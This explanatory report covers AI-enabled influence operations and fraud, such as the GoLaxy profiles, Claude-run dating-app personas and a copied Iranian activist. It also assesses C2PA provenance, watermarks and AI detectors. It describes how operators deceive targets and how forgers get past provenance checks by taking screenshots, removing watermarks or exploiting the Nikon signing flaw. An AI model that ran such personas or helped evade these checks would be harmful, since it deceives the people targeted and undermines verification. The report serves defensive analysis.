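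Operators who post in public also learn little about whether they have changed anyone's mind. Anthropic linked one influence platform, aimed mainly at Malaysia, to a technology company in Istanbul. Its dashboards tracked likes and views for each politician, but the platform's own network of about a thousand fake accounts had produced them. A chatbot in a private conversation gets better feedback from the person's replies, and a fraudster can tell that a scheme worked when the victim sends money.

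### The GoLaxy documents

The best-known evidence of political influence aimed at individuals comes from GoLaxy, a company in Beijing. In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former US government technologist who advises Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages in Mandarin that appeared to be the company's internal documents. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes how he studied them with Brett Benson, a political scientist at Vanderbilt.

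GoLaxy's documents describe a system that collects millions of data points from social media, builds psychological profiles, and uses DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to run fake accounts that adapt to the people they talk to. The documents list profiles of 2,000 American public figures, at least 117 Republican members of Congress and thousands of right-wing influencers. They describe personas designed for a single target, already at work in Hong Kong and Taiwan and possibly in the United States. By contrast, Goldstein says that a decade ago he would sort people into groups using 10 or 20 variables.

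GoLaxy's profile of a member of Congress shows that the company collected information, but not that it contacted that person. Goldstein and Benson have put the archive online in *The GoLaxy Documents*. Neither their introduction nor The Record's account describes a conversation between a persona and its target, or measures whether a persona changed anyone's opinion. Goldstein says the personas are tailored to the individual "in theory".

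Documents like these may also be exaggerated. Some of Cambridge Analytica's staff doubted the firm's publicity. The seller of the Malaysian platform called it "military-grade", yet Anthropic found no evidence that its content had spread into real communities. GoLaxy denied everything when The New York Times asked for comment, and parts of its website, including a section on government relationships, disappeared at about the same time. The deletions suggest the company had something to hide about its clients, but they provide little evidence of how well its product works.

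A Chinese operation that OpenAI exposed in February 2026 makes GoLaxy's method more plausible but its success less likely. Someone associated with Chinese law enforcement had been using ChatGPT to edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to these reports, 300 people in one province worked on influence operations, and teams used Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, that they could run on their own computers. The teams used AI to profile people as well as to write posts. But according to one report, a unit made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) drew more than 300 shares or comments.

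### Forged documents and invented witnesses

Anthropic and OpenAI rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to 6, for the greatest impact. The table lists six recent campaigns, the first five reported by Anthropic and the last in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

| Campaign | Fabricated material | Intended audience | Rating |
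|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Forged letters from the police and defense ministry, slanted news | The whole country | 4 |
| Operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Ghost-written testimony, reports under a copied charity's name | A United Nations council, European politicians, social media users | 3 |
| Pro-Awami League operation in Bangladesh | False news stories and images | The party's rural supporters | 3 |
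| Commercial platform aimed at Malaysia | Invented allegations in fake intelligence dossiers | Voters in each of 222 constituencies | 2 |
| Operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement | A copied activist, AI-made speakers, false news | Groups of Iranians and dozens of profiled individuals | 2 |
| Chinese operation on US data centers | Comments and images from invented Americans | The US public | 1 |

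The Russian operation reached the most people because it had a radio station. Anthropic explains its findings as a whole the same way. Most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement, and state media had the widest real audiences. Anthropic also notes that it shut down several operations before they could build an audience, which partly explains the low engagement.

The operation linked to the Emirates wrote complete testimony about the conflict in Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, so that a government's message would sound like the experience of independent local witnesses. Anthropic's list of trends describes the testimony as delivered, but in its account of the case Anthropic says it cannot confirm this. Unlike the nurse whose story Dana received, the speakers were real people, but listeners would be similarly misled about whose words they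 were hearing.

The Iranian exile operation, which Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), came closest to personalized synthetic evidence. The operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realize they were talking to an AI. The operators also analyzed about 52,000 archived messages and compiled psychological files on dozens of people inside Iran. They animated AI-generated speakers to look like ordinary Iranians who supported the movement's program.

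However, the one fabricated news item that Anthropic describes in these conversations was a headline that the accounts sent to more than 30 contacts at once, even though the operators had a profile of each person and a private channel to them. The operators may have tailored other items, since Anthropic describes only part of what it found. But it would also make sense to tailor only the conversations. A false headline is more believable if several friends have seen it, and different versions would be easy to expose if two contacts compared them.

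Another operator, whose goals matched those of China's state security services, did tailor its deception to individuals, but to recruit them rather than to change their beliefs. The operator looked for people in Syria who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned, and who might have access to Uyghur military units. Claude helped write messages to them in Syrian Arabic, which the operator could not speak. The operator then offered to pay some of them for information.

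The less targeted campaigns often used true material. The Chinese accounts that blamed data centers for rising electricity prices posted links to genuine news about the power grid with their comments. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, selected truths misled wary users more than fabrications did. An operator who attaches an invented person to a real article gets some of the same protection against users' suspicion.

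Biddle (2025) reports in *Pentagon Document* that the United States wants technology for AI-generated propaganda campaigns overseas. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran*, Schneier (2025) cites an assessment that the Israeli government or a closely supervised contractor ran such a campaign. The security company Recorded Future (2026) reports that Iran uses AI to exaggerate its military effectiveness and to fabricate support for the regime.

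### One victim, one fake

A fraudster can succeed by deceiving just one person. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) warns that criminals take photographs from social media, alter them, and send them to relatives as proof that they have kidnapped the person shown. The message usually demands a ransom and often threatens immediate violence. The picture would mean little to a stranger, but the family recognizes the face and has good reason to fear that the message is true.

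In the best-known corporate case, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to fraudsters in early 2024. According to Hong Kong police, the employee first suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and several colleagues. Seeing familiar faces made the employee think forgery was less likely. The fraudsters only had to mislead the employee about who was giving the order.

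Other scams offer people evidence for what they hope. OpenAI found accounts, probably in Cambodia, that posed as lawyers who could recover money for people already defrauded by other criminals. The scammers used ChatGPT to make a fake New York State Bar Association membership card and false attorney registration records. Their messages suggested that some victims had lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify this. The card was generic, but the scammers targeted people who badly wanted to believe it.

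The largest known operation of this kind was a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, the studio used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk with at least 25,000 people. Claude sent about 2.4 million messages in that time, a little under 100 per person. The studio advertised the service as fully human and hired real people to handle live video calls and follow users on social media. It had roughly one real person for every three AI personas, which suggests that a few real encounters were enough to make the rest believable.

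The FBI first counted such losses in its report for 2025, which recorded 22,364 complaints involving AI and losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That is about $40,000 per complaint. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of this and that the FBI thinks its totals may be too low. Victims who never realized that a voice or face was artificial would not mention AI in their complaints.

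These figures show that fraud with AI makes money, but they don't measure how much the AI contributed. Investment scams took $8.6 billion in total, so about 93% of the losses came from cases with no confirmed use of AI. Criminals were already good at running these scams without AI. Finding out whether a cloned voice makes a family more likely to pay than a text message alone would require an experiment, and nobody could ethically run a realistic one.

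Forged evidence can also be useful for deceiving individual officials and moderators. The Chinese reports that OpenAI read describe forged US county court documents, which operators showed to a social media platform to try to get a dissident's content removed. A Chinese official noted that nobody had carried the attempt through but that it showed potential. In other cases, the operators apparently supported false complaints with AI-generated screenshots. A moderator who accepts such evidence has been led to a false belief by a forgery made for moderators, although OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* calls the tactic "not persuasion in the traditional sense" because its purpose is to exploit a platform's rules. The moderator's decision could silence a critic within hours, unlike a voter's change of mind.

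### Do laboratory effects carry over to politics?

People who expect AI to matter a great deal in real campaigns point to falling costs and growing abilities. DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) report in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel ran campaigns in which hundreds of AI agents opened fake accounts, filled them with false posts and coordinated their messages with very little human help. US officials and researchers considered these campaigns crude. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, quotes Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's intelligence committee, who expects the tools to help foreign actors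 "identify audiences to target". Drozdiak adds that it was not clear in October whether anyone was using them that way in the midterm elections.

DiResta's article also leaves open whether such campaigns influence public opinion. Simon, a sceptic, accepts that AI can persuade and that it has outdone experienced fundraisers in an experiment. But he thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

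A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about:

average shift in the population = share reached × share who pay attention × effect on those who do.

Experiments with paid participants set the first two terms, reach and attention, to 100%. Suppose an AI moves attentive people by 9 points, roughly as in *The Levers*. If a national campaign reaches 2% of voters and one in ten of them pays attention, average opinion moves by 0.018 points. In the incinerator town, a group with access to neighborhood chats might reach half the voters and hold the attention of half of those, moving average opinion by 2.25 points. The reach and attention figures are invented, but under this formula a local vote looks like a much more realistic target than a national one.

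Cost estimates also suggest that reaching people is the main obstacle. Simon cites a calculation by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods. Generating the text costs almost nothing (Timm and colleagues paid less than half a cent per debate), so nearly all of the $48 to $75 is probably the cost of getting voters to listen.

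Evidence from outside the laboratory mostly supports the skeptics. AI companies keep finding operations with almost no audience, and the eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot had little effect on political views. The Reddit experiment supports the opposite view, but its setting was unusually favorable to persuasion because the people who posted there wanted counterarguments.

Propaganda may work without persuading anyone. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes how Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub studied invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, spread by a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. The researchers followed the stories through social media and into Google searches. On this view, Russian operations now rarely try to change beliefs and instead aim to change what people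 talk about. Experiments that measure opinion before and after a message would miss that effect.

Tailoring would probably work against an operator who wants to dominate conversation, because Dana's neighbors can't discuss a fake that only she has seen unless she passes it on. Such an operator has a reason to prefer one generic story. There is a reason to tailor when the goal is to get a particular person to do something.

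Chatbots may help propagandists get people's attention. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already paying attention and has chosen the source. Although the video was public and not tailored to anyone, a chatbot could repeat its claims privately in answer to a voter's question, and the propagandist would not need a profile of that voter.

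### What private delivery hides

The record of failed campaigns may leave out successful ones because they are harder to detect. Journalists and fact-checkers find public posts, and researchers count their shares, but nobody outside a private chat sees a forged lab report sent to one gardener. Anthropic discovered the imitation of an Iranian activist because the operators used its model, not because any of his contacts complained. The AI comments on Reddit were public, yet they came to light only because the researchers disclosed them.

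The Breakout Scale has the same limitation. It measures how far content spreads, so an operation that held private conversations with 50 people and convinced every one of them would get a low rating. The most individually targeted campaign in the table scored only 2, but for this reason the score is poor evidence that its targeting failed.

AI developers can see a campaign while the operator is still preparing it, but only if the operator uses their models. The Chinese units relied heavily on models they ran themselves, and the agents Frenkel and colleagues describe were built on freely available Chinese models, mostly with the safeguards turned off. OpenAI notes that many of the tactics in the Chinese reports could not be matched to visible activity. Outside scrutiny has also weakened in the United States. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) writes that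 the country has dismantled its infrastructure against disinformation, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center.

How much comfort to take from the lack of known cases depends on how likely somebody would be to notice one. Suppose a private campaign sends fakes to n people, and each has a chance q of recognizing the fake and reporting it to someone who makes it public. The chance that the campaign comes to light is

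1 − (1 − q)^n.

Hearing nothing about a campaign is much stronger evidence against a large one than a small one. If q, the chance that any one target exposes the campaign, is 1 in 10,000, a campaign aimed at 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of being exposed, and one aimed at 30,000 people has about a 95% chance. Someone who starts with a 50% estimate that such a campaign exists and then hears nothing should lower it to about 47% for the smaller campaign and about 5% for the larger one.

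The value of q is unknown, but the comparison with fraud suggests it is low for politics. A family that pays a ransom discovers the trick when the missing relative comes home, and the employee at Arup could ask the real finance chief. Their losses give them a reason to call the police, so the FBI has figures to publish. A voter who changed her mind about an incinerator because of an invented nurse has lost no money and may never learn that she has anything to report. If one person in a million would expose such a fake, even the campaign aimed at 30,000 people would have a 97% chance of staying hidden.

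## Can C2PA and other provenance tools expose it?

Fakes that arrive privately can go unnoticed, so it would help if people's phones could check incoming files. Existing tools can expose a fake if its maker leaves the marks of its origin in place. A forger can usually defeat them by taking a screenshot or choosing software that adds no marks. The tools are more useful to honest sources, who can use them to prove that a file is theirs and unaltered.

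### How a C2PA record works

The main standard for recording a file's history, or provenance, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began the work in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The records are publicly called Content Credentials. Using them is voluntary, and C2PA says more than 6,000 of its members and affiliates have working applications.

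Suppose an inspector from the river authority photographs the water below a real incinerator with a camera that supports the standard. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, the camera's software takes these steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the photograph, such as the model of the camera and the time of the shot.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the photograph. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different string. Nobody can practically construct another file with the same hash, so storing it as an assertion ties the record to this photograph alone.
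3. It gathers the assertions into a claim, which lists each one with its own hash. Anyone who later swapped one assertion for another would leave a mismatch.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number inside the camera. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only someone with the private key can make one.
5. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to the signer, and stores the whole record inside the image file.

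An app that supports the standard can then check the photograph. It recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and traces the certificate to an authority on the C2PA Trust List. Web browsers check websites with the same kind of certificate (C2PA white paper, 2025). If somebody has painted out a fish, the hashes won't match. If everything matches but the certificate doesn't trace to a listed authority, the record is "valid" but not "trusted". The official list dates from January 2024. Earlier signers could use an interim list, which the coalition planned to freeze on January 1, 2026, according to a presentation by Quinn (2025), who runs IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

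The camera should also ask an independent authority for a time-stamp, which proves that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. Without a time-stamp, the record stops being valid when the certificate expires.

If the authority's press officer crops the photograph, its hash changes. An editing program that supports the standard therefore writes a new record, with a new hash and its own signature, and keeps the camera's record inside as an "ingredient". A montage of three photographs has three ingredients, each of which may have ingredients of its own. A viewer can fully check only the newest record, because the file no longer contains the original pixels. For the ingredients, the viewer has to rely on the checks that the editing program made and stored when it imported them.

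The C2PA specification separates the assertions that the signer makes from those that the software merely collects, and the signer vouches only for the first kind. If the inspector types the caption "no harm to fish here", the caption is collected material, and the signature does not make the camera's manufacturer responsible for it.

### Watermarks, fingerprints and AI detectors

A C2PA record is stored beside the picture in the file, so it is easy to lose. C2PA acknowledges that its design does not prevent someone from deleting the entire record. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Microsoft, examines ways to recover a deleted record.

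An invisible watermark is a pattern of slight pixel changes that people cannot see but a matching decoder can read, often even after somebody has resized or compressed the picture. It can hold an identification number, which an app uses to look up a copy of the provenance record in an online repository. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the picture's general appearance. Unlike a cryptographic hash, it stays the same after small changes to the picture, so a service can match an altered copy to the original in its database. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the picture, but the service must already have the original's fingerprint.

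Watermarks also work without C2PA. Google embeds one called SynthID, and OpenAI puts invisible markers in videos from Sora, its video generator. Each company's decoder finds only that company's signal. If Google's decoder finds nothing in a picture, another company's software may have made it, somebody may have removed the watermark, or the picture may be genuine.

AI detectors look for patterns that generators leave by accident, so they need no cooperation from the company whose software made the picture. The Post reported in October 2025 that the detectors had proved unreliable and that social media platforms had not widely deployed them. Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine pictures. If one picture in 100 is fake, out of 10,000 pictures it flags 90 fakes and 495 genuine ones, so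 a flagged picture has about a 15% chance of being fake. In a newsroom where half of the pictures submitted for checking are fake, about 95% of the pictures it flags are fake.

General-purpose chatbots are poor substitutes for provenance tools. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) report in *AI Fools Itself* that three leading chatbots failed to recognize Sora videos without a visible watermark in 78% to 95% of prompts. The Decoder found that ChatGPT confidently denied that a video had Content Credentials when it did.

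| Tool | What it needs in advance | Does it survive a screenshot? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA record | The signer's software must add it | No | Anyone can delete it |
| Invisible watermark | The generator must embed it | Often | Skilled attackers can remove it |
| Fingerprint | A database must hold the original's fingerprint | Often | Different pictures can match by accident |
| AI detector | Nothing | It examines the picture itself | It makes mistakes in both directions |

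### Four ways to make the photograph of dead fish

Owen, the undecided angler, receives a fake photograph of dead fish below another town's incinerator. What he can find out about it depends on how the group made and sent it.

If the group uses a generator that follows the C2PA standard, the file contains a signed record of its origin. For an AI-generated video, the record must include a "created" action that identifies the source as an AI model. The Sora video that The Post used had a record with the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". Owen could see that AI had made the picture if the original file reached him and he opened it in an app that displays such records. The group could not change the record to name a camera without breaking OpenAI's signature, but it could delete the record or avoid creating one.

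Many tools add no record. When The Post ran its test, the version of Sora for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a visible watermark. A forger can also run a freely available model on their own computer, as the Chinese units in OpenAI's reports did. Owen's app would find no record, but most genuine photographs have none either. He would have to rely on an AI detector or somebody who knows that stretch of river.

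A screenshot produces a new file with a new hash and no provenance record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that re-encoding and most uploads also remove records. The Decoder found that right-clicking some Sora videos and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without credentials. Guides to removing the visible Sora logo appeared on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week of the app's release, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025).

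An invisible watermark could survive the screenshot and let an app find the original record. But the hash in that record would not match the screenshot, so the app could show only that the screenshot probably came from an AI-generated picture. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from records, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all 20 required an exact match between the file and the hash in its record. The researchers recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to investigators. Under that policy, Owen would learn nothing about the screenshot even if its watermark were intact.

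They are cautious because attackers can also make genuine pictures look fake. Suppose a witness photographed real dead fish floating below an incinerator. The plant's owner could put the photograph through an AI editing tool, change a patch of sky, and circulate the result with its new watermark. A tool that reads only the watermark would show that the picture involved AI, but not that the fish were real. Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers the original picture and the edited region.

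Skilled forgers can also remove the watermark. Young and colleagues cite methods that do this almost perfectly with little loss of quality, and expect advanced attackers, such as governments, to defeat records, watermarks and fingerprints. Public decoders make removal easier, because a forger can keep altering a picture until the decoder no longer finds the watermark.

### The Nikon certificates

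A faulty or rigged device can attach a valid provenance record to a fake. In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera to help photographers confirm that their images were authentic. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way around it, as PetaPixel reported in *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025).

Horshack had two of the cameras and had set up only one to sign pictures. He used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!", then moved the memory card to the signing camera. He used that camera's multiple exposure mode, which overlays two pictures, to combine the graphic with a black frame shot with the lens cap on. The camera signed the result as its own photograph, and a public checking site accepted it. He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner,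 according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The cryptography was intact, with a matching hash and a real signature, but the pixels had never come through the signing camera's lens.

Nikon suspended the service and told users in September that it would revoke the certificates. But revoking a certificate works only if the verification software checks for revocation, and PetaPixel reported that the available tools did not do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his signed images correctly failed.

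The problem lasted into 2026. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) date the cancellation to November 2025. Months later, they found that an Adobe checking tool still marked the signature on an AI image from the Nikon camera as valid. Another tool, Verifieddit, marked it as invalid, and neither mentioned the cancellation. The coalition had approved both tools. Its specification makes checking for cancellation optional to protect privacy, since asking an authority about a certificate can reveal what somebody is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that a downloadable list of canceled certificates, which the specification forbids, would protect privacy better.

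A dishonest signer may not need to exploit a flaw. The group could print its fake photograph and photograph the print with a properly working camera. Every assertion in the record would be true, because the camera did take that picture at that time. An attacker could also steal a signing key from a device. Young and colleagues think that ordinary offline cameras cannot give high-confidence records, and recommend keeping keys in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware. That would make keys harder to steal, but the camera would still sign a photograph of a print.

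### What a record can and cannot establish

A signature identifies who vouched for a file, but it does not establish that the file shows what somebody says it shows. C2PA's official explainer says that provenance alone cannot tell a viewer whether content is "true, accurate or factual". *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites guidance from national cybersecurity agencies warning that legitimate signers can still sign misleading statements. If the group sends Owen a genuine photograph of fish that died in a heatwave and blames an incinerator, the photograph's provenance record will contain no errors.

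Records can also mislead about place and time. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location data in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and an approved checking tool displayed the false location without a warning, because the camera had left that part of the file out of the hash. Someone could use this method to make a real photograph of dead fish from another country appear to come from the incinerator's outflow. The researchers also replaced time-stamps without detection. A signed image from a pilot program of Arizona's Secretary of State passed a check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file was unchanged.

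Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA fails all its security goals and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism or legal evidence. That advice is reasonable, but the failures are less serious for everyday use than they sound, because the attacks they describe depend on a compromised key or affect details such as the date and location. If someone without a key alters the pixels of a signed photograph, the image will still no longer match its signed hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification include some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

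How suspicious a missing record should make Owen depends on how many genuine pictures have one. Let g be the share of genuine photographs that reach viewers with their records intact, and assume that the forger's pictures never have one. The absence of a record then multiplies the odds of forgery by

1 / (1 − g).

If Owen thinks there is a 10% chance that the picture is fake, and only 2% of genuine photographs arrive with records, finding no record raises that chance to 10.2%. If 90% of genuine photographs arrived with records, it would rise to 53%. These shares are invented, but Young and colleagues say that most files will have no record, watermark or fingerprint match until C2PA is more common. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without credentials. Young and colleagues expect people to become more suspicious of such files as records spread,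 which could harm people who film abuses but lack the right equipment.

### What platforms do with the records

Social media platforms could raise g considerably by keeping provenance records and showing them to users. In October 2025, The Post uploaded one Sora video with intact Content Credentials to eight platforms. All eight removed the record, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description note that users had to click to see. The note called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. Removing records from genuine photographs would also prevent honest users from proving where their pictures came from.

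Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labeled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labeled only content from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from theirs.

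Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

Many of the failures came from incompatible formats. According to IPTC, OpenAI and Google put the AI disclosure inside a C2PA record but use different versions of the standard, while Meta uses an older, unsigned photo metadata format that IPTC maintains. LinkedIn recognized everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta, and Pinterest recognized OpenAI's and Meta's content but not Google's. This probably explains why both platforms scored 67%. IPTC recommends that AI companies include both kinds of data, but anyone can edit the unsigned kind, so it helps only with people who are not trying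 to deceive.

Indicator tested whether platforms recognize AI content whose makers have marked it, but a forger would remove the marks before posting. So even the 67% figure is probably far higher than the share of deliberate fakes these systems would catch.

After new legal requirements for public detection tools took effect in August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organization, then tested the tools that AI companies offer. They looked at 13 companies and ran 243 tests. Indicator reports that seven companies appeared to have no dedicated public tool, and that only one of the other six had a tool that recognized all of the company's own images. Even if all 13 had perfect tools, someone in Owen's position might have to try every one, because he would not know which company's software made the picture. None of the tools would recognize a picture made with another company's model.

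### Why tailored fakes are harder to expose

The platform tests covered public posts, but a fake made for one person can arrive in a private message. A company that runs an encrypted messaging service cannot inspect the pictures people send, so any check has to happen on the recipient's phone. Sending the picture may also remove its provenance record.

Tailoring also weakens fingerprinting. Platforms use fingerprints to find new copies of images they already know are harmful. If the group generates a different photograph for every angler, the database has no earlier copy to match, and exposing one fake does not help platforms identify the next.

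Ruth's lab report is another problem, because most of these tools work best on photographs, audio and video. A PDF can have a C2PA record, but a forger could invent the dioxin levels and type them into an ordinary word processor. The record would correctly show that a word processor made the file, as it might for a genuine report. A watermark may not help either if the forger uses an image generator to imitate a scanned page, because Young and colleagues say no robust watermarks exist yet for pure black-and-white images.

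Fabricated text is even harder to expose. Since version 2.3, from December 2025, the C2PA specification has described how to hide a provenance record in plain text using invisible characters. The group can remove this record by retyping the invented nurse's story. Some AI companies could instead watermark the text through word choice, but Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing defeats all such methods and that they work less well on short passages, such as a one-paragraph testimonial. When somebody repeats a statistic in conversation, there is no file to check.

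Even a tool that perfectly identified AI-written text would tell Dana little about whether the nurse exists or whether asthma admissions doubled. A real nurse could use a chatbot to polish a true account, and a liar could write a false one by hand. The core C2PA standard does not cover people's identities, although extensions to it do.

### Helping honest sources prove authenticity

The best argument for provenance records is that they help honest sources show where their material came from, not that they catch forgers. Young and colleagues recommend shifting from marking what is synthetic to "certifying reality itself". Marking fakes depends on the cooperation of the people who make them, while an honest source benefits from a record and has no reason to delete it. Leica released the first consumer camera with C2PA signing in October 2023, and Canon and Google have since added it to some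 devices.

This approach can work long before most files have records. When Ruth sees a report with a laboratory's name on it, the relevant g is the share of that laboratory's genuine reports that reach people with a valid signature. If the laboratory signs every report and publishes the originals on its website, g could be close to 100%, and an unsigned report in its name would be very suspicious. The river authority could do the same for its photographs and the hospital for its admission figures. A journalist could then check any of these in seconds without judging whether a picture looks real.

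Signing would also make it harder to put a false claim under a name that the viewer already trusts, which is one advantage of tailoring. A forger who knows that Ruth trusts a certain laboratory would need its private key, or would have to hope that she never checks the signature. Most people may not check, so apps would have to do it automatically and show the result where people read the report. Even then, people might not believe the notice.

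Provenance records can also protect sources. In one of C2PA's examples, a witness films police violence at a protest, and a human rights organization removes the witness's identity from the record while keeping the proof of where the footage came from. This helps only witnesses whose devices support the standard.

Forgers can respond by attributing fabrications to sources that do not sign anything, such as a passer-by with an old phone or a nurse who wants to remain anonymous. Genuine reporting often uses such sources, so viewers cannot ignore them. But Ruth has less reason to trust a stranger's unsigned reading than a reading from a laboratory she knows.

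## Do labels, warnings and corrections undo the effect?

Telling people that an item is fake usually weakens its effect without removing it, and telling them only that AI made it often changes little. Corrections that address the false claim itself work better, at least when people see them right away. General warnings about deepfakes also make people doubt genuine evidence.

A viewer who is certain that an item is forged should give it no weight, and one who is nearly certain should give it almost none. For example, suppose a resident thinks there is a 30% chance that a bridge is unsafe and then reads a leaked inspection report. If he is 90% sure the report is forged, his estimate should rise only to about 32% by Bayes' rule.

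### Warned viewers still rely on the fake

Much more of the effect persists in real viewers. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed Americans a video in which a hidden camera seems to catch John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting that he took a bribe. Some participants saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with a different actor's face. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

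The table gives the average ratings from the second experiment, which had 275 participants. The control group's average was −0.29.

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The deepfake raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control group's when viewers got no warning and 0.91 points when they got the specific warning, so more than a third of the effect remained. These figures are rough because each group had fewer than 50 people.

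The deepfake still influenced people who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the deepfake with a warning agreed it was fake. They still gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, and more than half of them relied on what he said in the video. A third experiment, with a fictional vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat, had similar results.

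Many of those who recognized the fakes pointed to flaws in the video and did not mention the warning. A flawless deepfake would not give viewers those clues. The real recording in the last row of the table is a fair stand-in for one, because it had no flaws to find and participants were falsely told it was a deepfake. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained in that case.

Carter is a character in a story, so some participants may have treated the video as the researchers' way of telling them the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky cannot rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested it. The deepfakes of Pelosi and Buma, both real politicians, also did damage among viewers who found them hard to believe.

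*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British adults. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a woman saying on a podcast that she saw a local politician at the wheel. A warning that the video was a deepfake lowered ratings of his guilt, but the ratings stayed clearly above those from people who had seen no video.

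In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the damaging introduction together removed only about half of the effect her accusation had when she was introduced as a doctor and there was no warning.

Psychologists call this persistence the continued influence effect. One explanation is that a retraction leaves a gap in people's account of an event, and they prefer a doubtful explanation to none. For example, somebody must have driven the car, and the fake witness names the only suspect. If so, warnings should work worst against forgeries that explain something real. If asthma admissions at Dana's local hospital had really doubled, exposing the invented nurse would leave her with no explanation for the rise. Owen's dead fish never existed, so exposing that forgery would leave him with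 nothing to explain.

In the same experiments, the woman was more convincing with an Indian accent than with a British one, possibly because British listeners notice flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when they know the accent well. Forgers who tailor a fake witness by giving her the listener's own accent might therefore make her easier to detect.

### Labels on arguments

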